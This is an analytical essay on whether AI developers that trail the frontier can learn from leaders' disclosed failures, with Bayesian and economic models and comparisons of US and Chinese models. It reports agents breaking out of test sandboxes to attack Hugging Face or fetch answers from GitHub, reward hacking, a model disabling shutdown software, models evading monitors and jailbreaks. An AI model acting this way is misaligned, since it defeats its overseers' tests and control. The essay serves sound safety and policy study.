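A developer that has already had the same failure can still use a disclosure to work out what to search for in its old records. This can help it diagnose that failure, but it comes too late to prevent it.

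The clustering also gives a follower several developers to watch, and only one of them needs to report a failure early. A Chinese company that trailed all three by the same distance could have started work from OpenAI's reports without waiting for Google's confirmation. But its time to prepare would still have depended on how far it trailed the first company to reach the dangerous ability. The earliest known break-in was in April, so a follower 120 days behind on that ability would have caught up in August, with at most six weeks to use the July disclosures.

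### How failures become known

News of a success spreads whether or not the leader wants it to. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) lists published papers, public access to models, hiring rivals' researchers and distillation among the ways that knowledge of AI leaks. Its best example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release showed that the method worked on a large scale, and rivals turned their efforts towards it. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later.

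Once o1 was released, anyone could use it and see what it did, but nobody outside a company can see an agent misbehave in a private test. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, doesn't help much either. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's claim that three Chinese developers drew more than 16 million exchanges from its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such answers can teach a model to write better code, but they don't include Anthropic's records of its accidents. A follower can therefore use released models and distillation to catch up while learning little about the leader's failures.

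The most regular source of warnings is the system card, in which a developer reports how it tested a new model and what it found. A system card can describe odd behaviour that never harmed anyone. But it usually comes out on the day the model is released, so a failure early in testing may not be made public for months, and a model that is never released may never have a card. Developers also largely decide what to include. Z.AI published no test results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had to produce its own.

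Incident reports are quicker and more specific, but a company has to know about an incident before it can report one. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the incident before OpenAI did. When OpenAI published its report, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, and Redwood Research added their own findings as outside investigators on the same day. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A follower needs this sort of detail to diagnose its own risk, and it would have been hard to work out from the victim's side alone.

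How much outsiders can investigate a model depends on who owns it. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without asking Z.AI. To measure the full abilities of the closed American models, it used versions with some safeguards disabled, which the public cannot get. This gives the leader an advantage in learning from the follower. American officials can examine a Chinese open-weight model as soon as it is released, while a Chinese developer can study a closed American model only through the service its owner offers.

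Legal duties to report incidents do little for a foreign competitor. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to tell a state office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, which is much faster than any of the detailed disclosures above. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the definition mostly covers events that cause death or injury or involve a risk of catastrophe, so it may not include a break-in during a test if nobody is hurt. The White House has a voluntary system for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risks before release, but it does not require anyone to publish an accident. The system reportedly leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

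American experts have raised this gap with their Chinese counterparts. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described unofficial meetings at which the Americans argued for reporting systems and for sharing information across borders before anything catastrophic happened. They suggested that the two countries could cooperate on testing and reducing risk without sharing models or sensitive technical details. The Chinese participants were more concerned with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Chinese experts also fear that joint testing could become a way of gathering intelligence on their companies, and that worry would also apply to sharing information about accidents.

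Employees are a less predictable source of information. Some speak out, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, though a public resignation is more likely to convey alarm than to explain what caused a particular fault. Others change employers and take their experience with them, which probably helps American rivals more than Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that a growing share of them stay there to work. Those who stay will not have seen an American company's accidents from the inside.

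The evidence suggests that language and censorship are only modest obstacles for a Chinese follower. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four long Western essays about advanced AI, one of them by Dario Amodei. A popular account on the messaging service WeChat summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared, and Duff estimates that coverage of that essay alone probably reached more than a million readers. About 85 per cent of the sources took no position on what they described, and Duff found the coverage serious and mostly sympathetic.

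The omissions were political. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial news service translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph in which he singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks that individual editors made most of these cuts without instructions from the state.

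Duff studied essays written to persuade a wide public. An incident report is drier and has a smaller audience, but it contains less that a Chinese editor would want to cut, and engineers at a Chinese AI company can read it in English. A one-day delay for translation is trivial compared with the 46 days or more that the leaders took to publish.

### What stays hidden

Developers sometimes have good reasons for keeping quiet. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it said most of the software flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so it couldn't publish many of the details. Geopolitechs reported in May that only Anthropic's researchers, a handful of trusted partners and some vetted security specialists had access. A Chinese competitor is unlikely to get that access, so it has to wait for the public version while others start their repairs.

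The case for withholding such details has become stronger. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. If even a published fix can help an attacker this much, a company whose agent has escaped through an unknown flaw has reason to say very little until everyone affected has installed the fix. This delay is responsible, but it leaves the follower less time to learn from the failure.

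Companies also have less admirable reasons to withhold details. A full account of an accident may reveal how a company trains its models, or give a customer grounds to sue. A company can satisfy a promise of openness by reporting what happened but not the training method that made it likely. A follower then knows about the danger but needs longer to diagnose the cause. In the Hugging Face example, two more weeks would have used up all the time the follower had left.

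Military systems are probably the largest area where followers cannot see the leader's failures. Arbel and Tokson note that the US Secretary of Defense has ordered the integration of AI into various military systems on the grounds that "speed wins", and that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. An armed force has little reason to tell a rival how its weapons go wrong. Disclosure of such accidents could take decades, which is longer than a follower could plausibly lag behind the leader.

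Some failures stay hidden because the leader doesn't know about them either. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to identify its own agents as the likely source, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public. Hugging Face, a technology company, could detect and investigate the intrusion. An agent that enters the systems of a small business with poor records might leave no trace, and its developer would then have nothing to disclose.

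## How much does watching the leader teach?

If a follower has heard of no failures, the leader's systems may be safe, or they may be dangerous and not have failed yet. The longer the follower goes without hearing of one, the more likely it is that the systems are safe, but how long is long enough depends on how often a dangerous system would fail where outsiders could see it.

### What a quiet period is worth

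Suppose there is a probability p that a new technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous, it fails visibly at random moments, λ times a year on average. If it is safe, it never fails. A dangerous technology then has a probability of e^(−λt) of getting through t years without a visible failure, while a safe one always gets through. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the technology is dangerous after t quiet years:

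p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

If p = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, a dangerous technology fails visibly once every two years on average, and 300 of 1,000 technologies that look alike to the follower are dangerous. After four months, about 254 of those 300 will still have shown no failure. Together with the 700 safe ones, they make 954 technologies with no visible failure, of which about 27 per cent are dangerous. The follower's initial estimate was 30 per cent, so it has learnt almost nothing. After four years, only about 41 of the dangerous technologies will have shown no failure, and they will make up 5.5 per cent of the technologies with no visible failure.

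| Quiet period | Chance of a visible failure if the danger is real (λ = 0.5) | Remaining chance of danger (λ = 0.5) | Remaining chance of danger (λ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15% | 27% | 30% |
| 7 months | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| 1 year | 39% | 21% | 29% |
| 2 years | 63% | 14% | 28% |
| 4 years | 86% | 5.5% | 26% |

Most estimates of China's lag fall in the first three rows. Four months without a visible failure would lower the follower's belief that the technology is dangerous from 30 per cent to 5 per cent only if a dangerous technology would fail visibly more than six times a year.

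The last column is for a danger that causes a visible incident once in 20 years on average. Even four years without one hardly change the follower's view of the danger. The worst failures are probably rare, so a follower learns least about them by watching the leader, unless the same faults also cause smaller, more frequent accidents. There is therefore good reason to count near misses.

A visible failure has a much larger effect. In this simple version, it proves the technology is dangerous, because a safe technology never fails. But the follower has less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing one in four months, since the technology must both be dangerous and fail in that time. A follower should therefore treat a failure as a strong reason to act and a few quiet months as hardly any reason to relax. Suppose a dangerous technology has a one-in-ten chance of failing visibly each month. Eight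 quiet months would then have lowered the invented company Birch's belief that the technology was dangerous from 30 per cent to about 16. That would have justified Birch in worrying about half as much, but not in cutting its own tests.

### What the formula leaves out

The table omits several factors that make silence weaker evidence. If half of all failures never become public, λ is 0.25, and after four quiet years the follower's estimate is 14 per cent instead of 5.5. Slow disclosure also weakens the evidence. If disclosure takes 46 days, as in the Hugging Face case, four months without news cover only about the first 74 days of the leader's experience.

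Safe technologies have accidents too. Suppose a safe one fails on average once every ten years and a dangerous one once every two. A single failure then raises the follower's belief that the technology is dangerous from 30 to 68 per cent, while four years without a failure lower it from 30 to 8. The follower can no longer be sure that an accident means the technology is dangerous, and has to find out what caused it.

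The formula also keeps λ fixed, even though AI developers replace their models every few months. A clean record for an old model is weak evidence about a new one with different abilities. A model also has more chances to fail when more people use it for more tasks. Outsiders can often see a company's results but not its precautions, so they may credit a clean record to a safe model when the leader's engineers were catching its mistakes. A follower that builds a similar model without engineers doing the same work would then have the failures the leader avoided.

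The calculation leaves out other developers the follower could also learn from. If three developers run the same kind of system and their failures are independent, λ triples, and four quiet months lower the follower's belief to 21 per cent. This helps only if all three systems and the follower's own share the danger.

### When everyone would rather watch

In the formula, t is the time the technology has been in use. If nobody runs the technology, it can't fail, and the follower learns nothing however long it waits. Economists have studied what happens when several companies each want another to go first.

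In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) imagine an economy coming out of a recession, in which some firms come across a risky opportunity to invest. Having an opportunity is a sign that conditions have improved. It would be a stronger sign if other firms had opportunities too, but a firm can find this out only by seeing them invest. Other firms' investments don't directly affect its profits, so they matter only as information, and waiting for that information delays any profits.

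In an example with two firms, good and bad times are equally likely. Each firm has a 70 per cent chance of an investment opportunity in good times and a 30 per cent chance in bad times. Investing costs 0.6 and pays 1 in good times and nothing in bad times, so a firm with an opportunity expects to gain 0.1 by investing at once. Delay reduces any gain by a tenth. If the firm could count on the other firm to invest whenever that firm had an opportunity, it would do better to wait and follow, which would be worth about 0.13.

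But the other firm would also rather wait. In equilibrium each invests at once with a probability of about 78 per cent, and at that rate waiting is also worth exactly 0.1, so the chance to watch gains the firms nothing on average. In the model generally, the loss from delay cancels the whole benefit of learning from others. When both firms in the example have an opportunity, there is also a 5 per cent chance that both wait. Each then sees the other do nothing and takes it as a bad sign, so neither ever invests, even though good times were 84 per cent likely given that both had an opportunity.

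Chinese AI developers are behind mainly because they lack computing power, and the American companies go first for reasons of their own. A developer that is behind anyway loses nothing more by watching. But a government that chose second place to learn from the leader would have to delay its own development, and in Chamley and Gale's model the loss from delay cancels the gain from learning.

Free riding is a related problem. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) summarises a 1999 model by the economists Bolton and Harris in which several players divide their effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one whose average return nobody knows. Each player sees the others' results, and so has a reason to leave the experiments to them. Players also have a reason to experiment, because good results today may persuade others to experiment tomorrow, which will produce more information.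 In equilibrium, the incentive to free ride is stronger.

In these two models, players look for signs that a risky option is worth taking. Keller and Rady study a case closer to the canary argument, in which players learn from bad news. Each company divides its work between a safe machine with a known running cost and a risky one that may be prone to expensive breakdowns. The risky machines are either all good or all bad, and every company sees every breakdown at once. Their example is the lithium-ion battery in passenger jets. After a series of suspected battery fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350.

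In the simplest version, a good machine never breaks down. As long as no machine breaks down, the companies grow more confident that the risky machines are good, at the rate given by the formula above with λ multiplied by the number of risky machines in use. After one breakdown, they all switch to the safe machine permanently.

In an invented example, the safe machine costs 1 a year, a breakdown costs 10, a bad machine breaks down every two years on average, and the companies discount future costs at 10 per cent a year. Under their equations, a company on its own will try the risky machine if it thinks the machine has a less than 60 per cent chance of being bad. Two companies acting for their joint benefit would try it at up to 73 per cent, because each gets the other's information as well as its own.

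Two companies that act separately fall short of this. They both use the risky machine fully only below 31 per cent. Between 31 and about 65 per cent, each holds back and leaves some of the testing to the other, and above that neither uses it. A lone company would stop sooner, at 60 per cent. The prospect of learning from each other's breakdowns makes companies willing to try a technology that each would have considered too dangerous if it were acting alone. At this end of the scale, watching makes developers bolder, whereas an advocate of the canary argument might expect it to make them more cautious.

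The limits depend heavily on the cost of a breakdown. Raising that cost from 10 to 100 lowers the lone company's limit from 60 per cent to 11 per cent. The model also assumes that a company is harmed only by its own breakdowns and survives them, which is reasonable for batteries but much less so for the worst AI failures.

When everyone is above the limit, nobody runs the risky machine, so nobody's belief changes again. Even if the machine is good, they never find out. Suppose every leading developer holds back a certain kind of agent because it looks too dangerous. A follower could easily mistake the lack of accidents with such agents for evidence that they are safe, and the first developer to release one will have only its own experience to learn from.

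None of these three models includes a reward for being first. Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, consider two firms where the first to invest gets a larger market share and the second learns from the first's result. Both firms hurry to invest first if the market share advantage is larger, and each tries to outwait the other if the information advantage is larger. Frontier AI in 2026 looked much more like a rush, in which a company that hears of a rival's accident still has a commercial reason to press on.

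### Learning how far ahead the leader is

A report of an accident often reveals the leader's capabilities as well as a danger. When the leader's agent finds an unknown flaw in another company's software and escapes through it, competitors learn that the leader has a system that can do this. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how such knowledge affects safety. Its model includes information about a rival's capability but not about its accidents.

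Two states race to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each has a certain capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. What remains is its performance in the race. The winner then uses the technology, and its chosen safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever wins. Here η (eta) is the degree of enmity between the two states.

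A state with better performance is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, m:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two performance levels. If m is 1, a developer with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time, so cutting corners gains little. If m is 20, the same lead raises that to 98 per cent. Decisiveness (m) tends to be low while a field is new and nobody knows which efforts will succeed. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons.

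Telling both states how their capabilities compare can make them either more or less careful. If one is far ahead, the other has little to gain from taking risks, and the leader can be careful. If they are close, both take more risks. In the extreme case where better performance always wins, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a gap of 0.3 gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster, a gap of 0.6 gives 33 per cent, and a gap of 0.9 gives none.

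When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes mostly from weak states, which suspect that they are behind and take risks to catch up. Whether openness is safer than secrecy therefore depends on how decisive the race is, which is measured by m. In the main numerical example, with η at 0.9, openness is safer when m is below about 6, and secrecy is safer when it is above. When m is 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time. States that don't know even their own capability are never more dangerous than states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them.

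Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the results with four historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind, gave its own programme priority and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race of the same years, the facts were secret. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they didn't have, and the US Air Force believed them. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and it went on to build more than 1,000. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Most of the states that could have openly built nuclear weapons chose not to, because everyone could see how far behind they would start.

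These four cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because researchers chose them to match its four predictions. The missile case is also an odd choice, since the model describes races to invent something new, and most of the American build-up consisted of making more of a weapon the country already had.

Under the model, the same disclosure may help or harm an AI follower. An account of why an agent escaped helps the follower fix its own sandbox. An account of how skilful the agent was may persuade the follower that it can catch up if it hurries, or that it is so far behind that it need not try. Beijing's push to match Mythos looks like the first response, though fear of attack explains it equally well. A leader that wants to warn its rivals without spurring them on should describe the cause of an accident in detail and say as little as possible about the agent's abilities,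 though for some accidents the cause and the abilities are hard to separate.

### Receiving the leader's safety research

A follower can also learn from the leader's research on preventing failures. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much this research helps a follower six months behind. The only failure in the paper's model is a catastrophe or a loss of control over AI. The model has no smaller accidents, so the estimates leave out anything the follower might learn from watching the leader fail.

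The leader starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finishes with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe along the way. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the risk at every moment by e^(−S). At its normal rate, the leader adds about 1.03 to S in a year, which cuts the risk at any later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

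The follower copies capability much more readily than safety. At the start, 81 per cent of its progress comes from methods that spread from the leader. In the basic version, none of the leader's safety knowledge spreads, and the follower learns about safety by itself at half the leader's normal rate. Gan compares this with a follower that does as much safety research as the leader normally does, and with one that keeps its slower safety programme but also adopts half of what the leader learns. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe if both carry on to the end.

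| What the leader does | Follower learns alone at half the rate | Follower learns alone at the leader's normal rate | Follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months to do safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Develops slowly throughout, with more safety research | 90% | 51% | 35% |

In a full-speed race, the leader's knowledge lowers the total risk by only five points. The last two figures in that row are equal because half the leader's normal rate plus the follower's own half makes one full rate. These totals understate the benefit to the follower because they include the leader's own 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which stays the same whatever the follower learns. The follower's chance of avoiding a catastrophe of its own rises from roughly 4 per cent to 24.

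A follower gains far more from the leader's knowledge when the leader slows down. A paused leader moves its spare computing power into safety research, which by Gan's formula more than doubles the rate at which it learns, and the follower gets half of what the leader learns. If the follower learns nothing from the pause, total risk falls only from 99 to 94 per cent, so on these figures the follower needs the leader to share its research as well as slow down.

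Nearly every number behind the table is an assumption. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the six-month lag come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed both the follower's half-rate of learning and the one-half share of the leader's progress that it adopts. He set the value of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the leader's risk to 40 per cent, which was the forecasters' guess for a different policy. He describes the numbers as a scenario and doesn't claim to have estimated the risk. Because of the model's structure, sharing would still help more when the leader does more safety research if the numbers were different, but the sizes of the effects would change.

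The table also depends on what happens when the leader finishes. If the leader's success ended the danger from both countries, for example because it could then stop the follower's systems from doing harm, the risk in a full-speed race would be 80 per cent. Only 13 percentage points of that would come from the follower, so the leader's knowledge could reduce the risk by much less.

The model also implies that a follower gets more warning time if the leader stops, because the follower soon has little left to copy and must cover the last part of the distance by its own research. If copied progress is u times the follower's own progress when the leader stops, then in a simplified version with constant speeds, catching up takes (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the original lag. For u = 3.9 the ratio is 2, so if the leader halted development after an accident, a follower six months behind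 would have 12 months to learn from it before drawing level.

This extra time shrinks if both countries stop, which is the "clock" of the title. Gan considers an agreement under which neither country develops stronger AI for 36 months, while both keep adding computing power. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, but only 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 after two years. The leader has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond, so both countries must pay for closer monitoring. In his main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If the follower matches the leader's safety research while the agreement lasts, cooperation becomes more valuable and can continue for 25.5 months.

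These dates are even less certain than the risk figures, because they also depend on how much each government values survival and control, and Gan says there is no evidence for choosing those values. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. His main example also uses lower risks than the rest of the paper. With the risks from the 75 per cent scenario, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a new race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead, the agreement lasts for a tenth of a month.

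## Do all developers meet the same dangers in the same order?

In Keller and Rady's model, the companies' risky machines are either all good or all bad, so each company can learn about its own machine from another's breakdown. The equivalent for AI is the third condition of the canary argument, the single-path assumption that all developers pass through the same capabilities and dangers in the same order.

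The assumption combines four claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

1. The same capabilities arrive in the same order.
2. The same dangers come with them.
3. The leader's remedies work for the follower.
4. The follower stays behind.

### Capabilities

Chinese and American developers start from nearly the same material. They first train a model to predict text from the internet, a stage called pre-training. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and that platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Chinese companies therefore train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet as their American rivals. They also use the same chips when they can get them. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from an AI conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues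 say that training the most advanced Chinese models still depends largely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the companies access through partners abroad.

If there is a common path, traits that appear in American models should appear in Chinese ones some months later. This happened with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional. Developers all aim for higher test scores, so rising scores would be only modest evidence of a common path. Probably no developer was aiming for evaluation awareness, so its appearance in both countries is stronger evidence.

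A model can also gain an ability that its developer tried to keep out. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous hacking material from a model's training data, and the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking test. This is only one test, but the result isn't surprising, because hacking draws on the ability to read and write code, which Moonshot's customers want.

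The part of training that developers have in common is shrinking, though. In post-training, which follows pre-training, a developer gives the model tasks and rewards good results. Qian cites an estimate that post-training used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67 per cent to 7. Developers can all use the same internet, but each chooses its own tasks and rewards, which affect what a model does when following an instruction would keep it from getting a good result.

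Scarce computing power also pushes Chinese developers towards particular designs. Many use a "mixture of experts", which divides a model into many small networks and runs only a few of them for each piece of text. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, or roughly 3 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. This makes a large model much cheaper to run. American developers have reasons to save money too. Since the leading ones don't publish the sizes of their models, outsiders can't tell how much the designs differ.

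Graylin and colleagues describe a more definite disadvantage of scarcity. Chinese engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to domestic chips, and several people at the conference argued that developers short of computing power have less left for safety tests. The trade-off is real, although these people had an interest in pointing it out because they were also asking for access to more American chips.

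Even if every developer eventually gets the same abilities, the order can change when the lag is longer for some abilities than for others. AISI's July estimates put open-weight models four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on long attacks across a network. Suppose the leader's models can carry out a certain long attack in January and find a certain kind of software flaw in March. A follower with those lags could find the flaws in July and carry out the attack in August. The leader would have had two months to practise containing long-running agents before any of them could find such flaws, while the follower would have models that could find the flaws before it had any of that practice.

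### Dangers

The best evidence that developers share dangers is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers intended. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville describes a 2016 OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game. The researchers rewarded the model for points as a stand-in for racing well, and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets over and over. It scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

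Developers can reward a model only for what they can measure, which is never exactly what they want. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is an inevitable result of sustained training towards an imperfect objective. If so, any developer that trains its models this way will meet the problem, whatever country it is in.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 provided the best-known Chinese example in August, when it reached GitHub during a cybersecurity test. The American company Frontier Security ran the test in a sandbox it had built with Inspect, free software from AISI, as *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) explains. A Reuters report on how China is preparing for AI to escape human control and The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) both incorrectly describe the sandbox as British. AISI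 called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect. AISI's own evaluation of Kimi K3, with CAISI in July, was separate.

Frontier's sandbox kept outsiders from getting in but let some requests out. Kimi K3 found this while examining its surroundings. It reached GitHub, a website where programmers share code, downloaded the test's official files and searched them for the answers. The first reports of Kimi K3's behavior came less than four weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In both cases, models went outside a test to deal with the test.

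But Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* emphasises that Kimi K3 used a route that was already open and didn't attack anyone. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw. The episode is therefore good evidence that Chinese and American models share a tendency, but not that they are equally skilled. The short interval isn't much evidence of the lag either, because older Chinese models might well have done the same thing in an insecure sandbox.

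Other tests have found similar behaviour. Irregular, a security research company, told Z.AI's GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Fangcun, an AI safety company in Beijing, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that after a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, but in only 2 per cent when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun's chief executive told Global Times, in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, that these problems are common in large models and not unique to DeepSeek.

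Researchers call such traits precursors of loss of control, meaning that they could help an AI system escape human control, even if it has not done so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists several, including reward hacking, strategic deception, power-seeking, and the ability to copy itself beyond its developer's computers. Thorbecke reports that a safety laboratory in Shanghai with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of losing control were already appearing and could be measured. Her column supports the claim that these dangers reach open-weight models too, but it gives no scores, so it can't show when they arrive or how severe they are.

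A study of 13 models, ten Chinese and three American, gives a reason to doubt that equally capable models are equally dangerous. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored each model on three factors: motives that conflict with what people want, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the scores because a model needs all three factors to be dangerous in this way. They then tested the models in 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when a model completed the harmful task and a monitoring system missed it.

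OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, mainly because the two differed in how well they evaded monitoring. Suppose two models both score 0.5 for motive and 0.8 for capability, but one scores 0.2 for evasion and the other 0.6. Multiplying the three scores gives 0.08 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. If the leader had the first model and a follower had the second, the follower could watch the leader and see only a third of the danger it was about to face.

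The overall scores correlated strongly with the failure rates (0.84, where 1 would be perfect), but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Huang and colleagues built the simulated cases from the same components as the scores. The finding that similarly capable models fail at different rates doesn't depend on the scoring formula. The study also isn't fully independent of Fangcun's tests, because its corresponding author, Dong Yinpeng, is Fangcun's chief scientist.

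Nobody has yet reported a Chinese equivalent of the Hugging Face attack. Chinese developers' technical papers describe agents that used network access their sandboxes already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. Colville found none that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or harmed an outsider's systems. Chinese models may not be skilled enough yet, or their developers may have kept such events quiet. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Chinese law requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of 857 Chinese models.

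### Remedies

A company that runs its model on its own servers can use a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It can also ban customers who keep asking for help with an attack. If the model proves more dangerous than expected, the company can withdraw it within hours.

None of this works on a downloaded copy of a model. The developer never sees the requests, so it can't filter them or ban the users who send them, and it can't withdraw the file from other people's computers. An open-weight model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can alter the model to get around this, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes. Even an excellent account of how the leader contained a danger can therefore be mostly useless to a follower that releases its weights.

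China regulates AI services rather than models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast about a two-week visit in July 2026, describes a belief among Chinese officials that the state could effectively recall a dangerous open-weight model. It could pressure cloud providers, remove the model from Chinese websites and use electricity data to look for unregistered operators. The podcast's host finds this plausible inside China but says no other government could do it. Copies abroad could not be recalled, and a biological weapon made with one could still harm China.

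Some safeguards are missing for reasons other than open weights. In December 2025, Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* described how researchers got instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models with a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had long since closed the loophole, and it terminated the researchers' accounts after they tried one such prompt. The researchers ran some of the tests on DeepSeek's own website, where the company could have filtered requests and banned users as OpenAI did. DeepSeek faced the same danger as OpenAI and had a remedy available, but had not managed to apply it.

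Safeguards also differ as much between companies as between countries. According to The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to trick, Google's and xAI's are easier, and Chinese models are easier still. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the American advantage in safeguards would disappear.

Remedies that change the model itself can remain in place after release. Moonshot tried removing hacking data, although the test result suggests that this removed little of the ability. The Cognitive Revolution mentions another idea, presented near the Shanghai conference, for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks. Developers would concentrate dangerous knowledge in a few of these networks, then switch them off or delete them. Deletion would be safer for an open-weight model, since users could turn networks back on if they were only switched off.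 AE Studio, an American company, published a similar method with Anthropic in July, so at least some remedies may suit both open and closed models.

Chinese companies have also begun to adopt the closed developers' approach. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its newest flagship model without its weights and Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights. As Chinese developers adopt more of this approach, they can use more of the leader's experience.

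### What distillation passes on

Distillation pulls developers together in ability and apart in safety. The follower's model improves at whatever its developer asked the leader's model about.

A developer that uses distillation, training its model on the outputs of the leader's model, doesn't acquire the leader's classifier, which is a separate program. When the classifier blocks a request, the follower gets no useful answer and has little reason to keep the exchange. The follower also doesn't acquire what the leader's engineers learned while building the model, such as which rewards made an early version cheat. A developer that reaches an ability slowly through its own experiments will probably have some minor accidents on the way. One that reaches it by distillation can skip those and have its first accident with a much more capable model.

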